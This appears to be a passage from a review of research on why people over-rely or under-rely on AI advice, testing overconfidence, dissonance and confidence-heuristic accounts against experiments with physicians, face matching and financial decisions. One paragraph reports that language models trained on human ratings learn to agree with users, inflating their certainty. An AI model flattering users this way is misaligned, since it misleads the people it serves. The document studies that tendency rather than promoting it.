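Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest asking users to estimate the probability themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. The program would then combine the two by Bayes' rule, and a slider would let users see how the result depends on their starting estimate. This differs from asking users how confident they are in their decision, because someone can be very confident in a decision without knowing how common the disease is. The method is still a proposal. A useful test would include both rare and common conditions. If base-rate neglect is responsible, the program should lower trust in positive results for rare diseases and raise it for common ones, whereas a program that only made people more cautious would lower it for both.

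### When the AI agrees

All the experiments on switching leave out errors where a person and the AI give the same wrong answer, because the person has nothing to switch to. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calls this false confirmation. Eleven physicians made 330 diagnoses in children with suspected ear infections, first alone, then with an AI, and then with an AI that explained its answers. More than two thirds of the errors were false confirmations. In interviews, the physicians seemed to accept the AI's agreement without looking further.

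These physicians were wrong before they saw the AI's answer, so this doesn't show that the AI caused two thirds of the errors. The share of errors that are false confirmations can even rise when physicians use an AI well. Suppose that in 100 cases a physician and an AI give the same wrong diagnosis in 10 and disagree in 20. If she settles 15 of the disagreements correctly, she makes 15 errors, and two thirds of them are false confirmations. If she settles 18 correctly, she makes only 12 errors, but the share of false confirmations rises to 83%. The harm done by agreement depends on how many of the 10 shared errors she would have caught if the AI had not reassured her. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group of physicians who reconsidered their diagnoses without any AI.

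Checking less when the AI agrees can also be sensible. If a physician and an AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the AI tends to repeat the physician's view. If it repeats her view half the time and otherwise gives its own answer, agreement raises the probability that she is right from 80% to only 86%. If it always repeats her view, the probability stays at 80%.

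*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on what physicians do when a program supports their view. Family physicians in England read a short description of a patient, gave a diagnosis, and then saw 12 suggestions from an imaginary decision aid. They could ask for up to seven further pieces of information before giving a final diagnosis. The list included the most likely diagnosis in one experiment but not in a later one. The researchers compared only the physicians who had given that diagnosis at the start.

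Physicians changed their diagnosis in 9.4% of cases when it was on the list and in 18.9% when it was not. But they asked for almost the same amount of information, 4.38 items versus 4.42, so the study gives little evidence that they checked less. It also doesn't show that keeping the diagnosis was a mistake, because the researchers had made the extra information neutral. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed to the difference in how often they changed their diagnosis.

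Physicians' own certainty was more clearly related to checking. Across the experiments where they could ask for information, those who were surer of their first diagnosis asked for less. Overconfidence could therefore still contribute to false confirmation. However, Kourtidis and colleagues measured how certain physicians were, not whether they were more certain than they should have been.

People may also prefer an AI that agrees with them. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review that had not been peer reviewed, argues that users of language models engage in motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards conclusions they already favour. They ask leading questions and stop when they get a fluent answer that suits them. Developers also train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement more highly than correction, so the models learn to agree. The review calls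 the resulting certainty "artificial confidence" because it comes from the way the conversation works rather than from new evidence. It also cites mathematical models in which even an ideal reasoner becomes too sure of a false belief after talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with her. In these models, warning her about this tendency does not solve the problem.

In motivated reasoning, unlike in the usual dissonance explanation, the user never comes into conflict with the AI. She gets the answer she wanted and feels no discomfort. A defender of dissonance theory could reply that she asks leading questions to avoid an uncomfortable answer. But the theory would then explain her trust by a discomfort she never feels, and researchers would have nothing to measure after the AI has answered.

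Convenience alone may explain some of these cases. The review begins with a manager who writes emails in Hebrew, has a language model translate them into Thai, and sends them without checking. He can't read Thai, so the translation doesn't confirm anything he already believed. He trusts it because it is fluent and checking it would take time.

Researchers could separate these motives by asking people some questions where they want a particular answer to be true and others where they don't care. A chatbot would agree or disagree with their first answers at random, and the researchers would count how often people opened a source to check. If people check less after agreement only when they care about the answer, motivated reasoning is the likely cause. If they check less after agreement on both kinds of question, they may just be treating agreement as evidence. If they rarely check even after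 the chatbot disagrees, the effort of checking probably deters them.

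## Can either account predict over-reliance and under-reliance?

An explanation can fit a result that it would not have predicted. To make a prediction, a researcher has to say beforehand which way reliance will change, so that some results would count against the explanation. Suppose one account implies a 90% chance that a group of users will follow an AI less than another group, while a second account implies that less and more are equally likely, and so doesn't predict the direction. If the group follows the AI less, the odds in favour of the first account over the second rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If it follows the AI more, those odds fall to a fifth of what they were.

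### What each account predicts

The table lists predictions for conditions that researchers can measure or control. "Overconfidence" here means overrating one's own answers. The confidence heuristic (taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy) is an alternative to both accounts.

| Condition | Overconfidence | Dissonance | Confidence heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence above accuracy | Under-reliance | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |
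| Self-confidence below accuracy | Over-reliance | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |
| User answers before, rather than after, seeing the advice | No definite prediction | More resistance to the advice | No difference |
| Feedback given | Under-reliance shrinks as people learn how accurate they are | No definite prediction | People stop following scores that prove wrong |
| Feedback withheld | Under-reliance persists | No definite prediction | People go on following scores that are too high or too low |
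| AI sometimes declines to answer | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | People follow its remaining answers more |

The first two predictions for overconfidence come from the disagreement formula, so they apply only when the AI's accuracy lies between the user's real accuracy and her own estimate of it.

Many of the cells for dissonance are blank because people can relieve the same discomfort by trusting the AI more or less. The theory makes a clearer prediction when people have committed to an answer, since a recorded answer should be harder to give up than an opinion about the AI. The confidence heuristic predicts that people will trust an AI's answers more if it declines to answer when unsure, because such an AI is presumably surer of the answers it does give.

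### Answering before the advice arrives

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on the timing of advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right about 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically on half of the face pairs and could ask for it on the rest. They asked on 27% of those pairs, and when they did, they agreed with the answer more often than when it appeared automatically. In the second, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but sometimes had to ask if they wanted its rating of how similar the faces were. They asked for the rating on 13% of pairs, and agreed with the AI less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for an answer when they were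 undecided and for a rating when they doubted the answer they had been shown. Neither experiment tests commitment, because people didn't have to record an answer before seeing the advice.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged pairs of photographs. In one block, they recorded their own answer, saw the AI's only if it was different, and then answered again. They switched in 44% of these disagreements. In another block, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs, and people agreed with it far more often. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people are more reluctant to accept advice once they have decided, which is what cognitive dissonance predicts.

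But the two rates come from different sets of pairs. People who answered first saw advice only on pairs where they had disagreed with the AI, while the rate for people who saw advice with every pair also includes easy pairs on which they would have agreed with the AI anyway. Counting every pair reverses the result, as the researchers note. From their figures, final answers matched the AI's on about 91% of pairs when people answered first and 89% when advice appeared with every pair.

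The initial answers give a fairer comparison. People working alone disagreed with the AI on 15.4% of pairs. If they would have disagreed equally often in the other block, showing the advice immediately removed only about 29% of those disagreements, whereas people switched in 44% of disagreements when they had answered first. Committing to an answer first therefore didn't make people more resistant to the advice, and may have made them less resistant. This doesn't cleanly refute dissonance, because advice that appears only after a disagreement also serves as a warning and gives people a second look at the faces. Measuring the effect of the second look would have required a group that answered twice without advice.

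Other comparisons of timing give mixed results. In a master's thesis, *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, Joaquin (2023) tested whether accurate advice from an algorithm could stop people reacting too little to new financial information. People who saw the advice first made better judgements than those who answered first. Those who answered first did not do significantly better than people who got no advice. In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi (2025) reports that people relied similarly on an AI's estimates of London house prices whether they saw them with the description or after making their own estimates. He had expected people to give more weight to advice that came first.

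Joaquin also reviews older experiments, mostly with human advisers. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) asked two-option questions about business news, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked for the dates of historical events, and Rader and colleagues (2015) asked people to guess ages from photographs. The table compares all these results.

| Experiment | Reliance when people answered first, compared with seeing advice first |
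|---|---|
| Sniezek and Buckley | About the same (86.5% of answers matched the advice, against 88%) |
| Koehler and Beauregard | Lower |
| Rader and colleagues, typical advice | Higher |
| Rader and colleagues, extreme advice | Lower |
| Joaquin | Apparently lower, judging by accuracy |
| Introzzi | About the same |
| Kokje and colleagues, all pairs | Slightly higher |

Dissonance predicts "lower" in every row. Rader and colleagues found the opposite for typical advice, because people who saw the advice first tended to ask themselves whether the person was older or younger than the adviser had said, and then moved their estimates away from that age. They did this more when they had little confidence in the advice.

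Even the results that match the prediction have simpler explanations. Joaquin attributes her results to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from whatever value comes first. Suppose a user would estimate a house at £400,000 and an AI says £500,000. If she starts from her own figure and moves 30% of the way towards the AI's, she ends at £430,000. If she starts from the AI's figure and moves 30% of the way towards her own, she ends at £470,000. Anchoring can explain both estimates without her feeling any discomfort.

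Effort could also make a user resist the advice, because she may not want to start again once she has worked out an answer. Or she may have found good evidence while working it out, which would make it reasonable to give the advice less weight.

Researchers could separate these explanations by preparing three groups differently and then giving them the same advice. The first group would record their own estimates. The second would see the same range of estimates, described as other participants' answers. The third would study the question for as long as the first group but record nothing. Anchoring should make the first and second groups resist the advice, while evidence gathered beforehand should make the first and third groups resist it. If dissonance also contributes, the first group should resist most and report the most discomfort about the disagreement.

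### Trust after one problem and acceptance of the next

Feedback should correct people's opinion of themselves, the AI, or both. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked people's trust in a simulated AI over 30 problems. Sixty people answered two-option science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed synthetic patients. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could change their answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

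The doctors and half of the others had a calibrated AI. The remaining 30 people had an overconfident one. The answers it marked with 90% confidence had, on average, a 77% chance of being right.

In all three groups, people who had just reported more trust in the AI were more likely to switch to its answer the next time they disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

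Trust predicted both kinds of mistake, but this doesn't favour overconfidence or dissonance. People who learn after every problem whether the AI was right should trust it more after successes and less after failures. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust ratings from the results so far. Trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with the difference between the AI's accuracy and the participant's own, but 0.43 with a running average of the AI's successes, weighted towards recent ones. People's trust seems to have depended more on the AI's recent record than on how it compared with their own. Overconfidence could still matter, because the comparison used people's real accuracy and they may have believed they were doing better.

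The overconfident AI produced the most moments of low trust, as the confidence heuristic predicts for people who get feedback. But it was also less accurate than the calibrated AI (64% versus 71%), so participants may have been reacting to its mistakes rather than its inflated confidence scores.

Researchers could use the same records to test the dissonance account. An AI's mistake is equally good evidence against the AI whether or not the participant followed its advice. If people defend their decisions, then among participants who trusted the AI equally beforehand, trust should fall less in those who followed the mistaken advice than in those who rejected it. A larger fall in those who followed it would suggest that people blame the AI for misleading them. Dissonance theory allows for both reactions, so researchers would have to state which they expected before looking at the data.

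In a further experiment, whenever participants' trust rose above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's answer and giving their own. Over-reliance fell, although the wait gave people no new information about the question, the AI or themselves. Some of the over-reliance at high trust therefore probably came from deciding too quickly, a cause that none of the accounts in the table of predictions covers.

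### When the AI declines to answer

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. In the preregistered experiment, 455 people first rated their own financial expertise, then made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they were right.

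About half of the participants saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. They had read beforehand that the AI would give advice when its input was judged useful. Everyone else received advice on every decision. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended to all participants a good option they had not chosen. The table shows how often they accepted the recommendation.

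| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The first column gives the overconfidence account limited support. People who rated their own expertise highly before seeing any advice accepted much less of it. But a high self-rating is overconfidence only if it exceeds the person's ability, and these figures don't show that it did. The AI also never gave bad advice, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

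The difference between the columns is harder for all three accounts to explain. According to the confidence heuristic, both groups should have accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes declined. Only the self-described experts did, and their confidence in its recommendations didn't rise significantly more than other people's. Their confidence in their own first answers didn't change significantly either, so they don't seem to have accepted more advice because they trusted themselves less.

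Dissonance yielded no prediction here, but one is easy to construct afterwards. Experts whom the AI contradicts less often would have less discomfort to relieve, and so less reason to reject its advice. Wolczynski and colleagues tested something close to this among the experts whose AI always gave advice. The number of earlier disagreements did not predict how much advice these experts later accepted. If anything, acceptance fell more among those with fewer disagreements. This evidence is weak because the test covers only a small part of the sample, but it does not support the dissonance explanation.

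Wolczynski and colleagues propose that experts tire of evaluating one recommendation after another. Experts whose AI sometimes declined to give a recommendation reported less mental effort (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), while other participants reported the same effort with either AI. The researchers say this difference in effort explains the effect on acceptance. By their own estimate, though, the lower effort raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, and the difference to be explained is 15.1 points. Participants also rated their effort after making all their decisions, so rejecting advice could have affected how demanding the task seemed.

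The timing fits fatigue better. When the experts' first answers were wrong, those with the AI that always advised accepted its correction 57% of the time at first and 41% later. With the AI that sometimes declined to advise, acceptance went from 61% to 67%. Declining to advise may therefore have prevented a loss of interest rather than made the advice more attractive. However, the fall from 57% to 41% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.082).

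### How much of the difference between people these measures explain

A measure can be clearly related to reliance and still predict poorly what a particular person will do. Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, but they grouped all the decisions by trust rating and correlated the rating with each group's average switching rate. This averaging removes most of the variation among individual decisions.

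Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10, and every rating is equally common. The correlation between the ratings and the group averages is then a perfect 1, but trust explains less than 4% of the variation in individual decisions. However the doctors' decisions were split between high and lower trust, that difference in trust can explain at most about 6% of the variation in whether they accepted a wrong diagnosis, and at most about 8% of the variation in whether they rejected a right one. The doctors' figures also mix differences between doctors with changes in the same doctor's trust over time.

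Measures of self-confidence predict reliance mistakes about as well. Ma and colleagues found correlations between calibration error and reliance mistakes that correspond to 12% of the variation between people in over-reliance and 16% in under-reliance, though part of that may reflect ability. Introzzi compared the weight that 82 people gave to advice with the weight that a statistical model recommended. People who were more overconfident in their first answers used advice less well (a correlation of −0.35, or about 12% of the variation). He scored too much weight and too little as equally bad, so the result doesn't show whether overconfident people relied on advice too much or too little.

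Introzzi also reports a model that explains 70% of the variation in how well people used advice. The model includes overconfidence, intelligence, personality and "egocentric bias", the average amount by which people gave advice less weight than they should have. Egocentric bias is nearly the same as the result the model is supposed to explain. For anyone who always gives advice too little weight, the bias determines the score for using advice well exactly. If the best weight is always 0.5 and a person always gives 0.3, her bias is 0.2 and her score is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

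There is less evidence about dissonance, which none of the experiments in this section measured. In Liu and colleagues' study of false AI answers, the dissonance participants reported, which may have been only doubt, corresponded to about 11% of the variation in their dependence on AI. But Liu and colleagues asked about dependence in general, not whether participants followed a particular answer.

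The abstention experiment shows how much these figures depend on the AI system. When the AI always advised, whether people considered themselves experts explained about 10% of the variation in whether they accepted a recommendation. When the AI sometimes declined to advise, it explained about 2%. With the AI that always advised, guessing that everyone accepts would be right about 65% of the time, and guessing that self-described experts refuse and everyone else accepts would be right about 70% of the time. With the AI that sometimes declined, knowing who the self-described experts were would not improve the guesses, because they too accepted more often than not.
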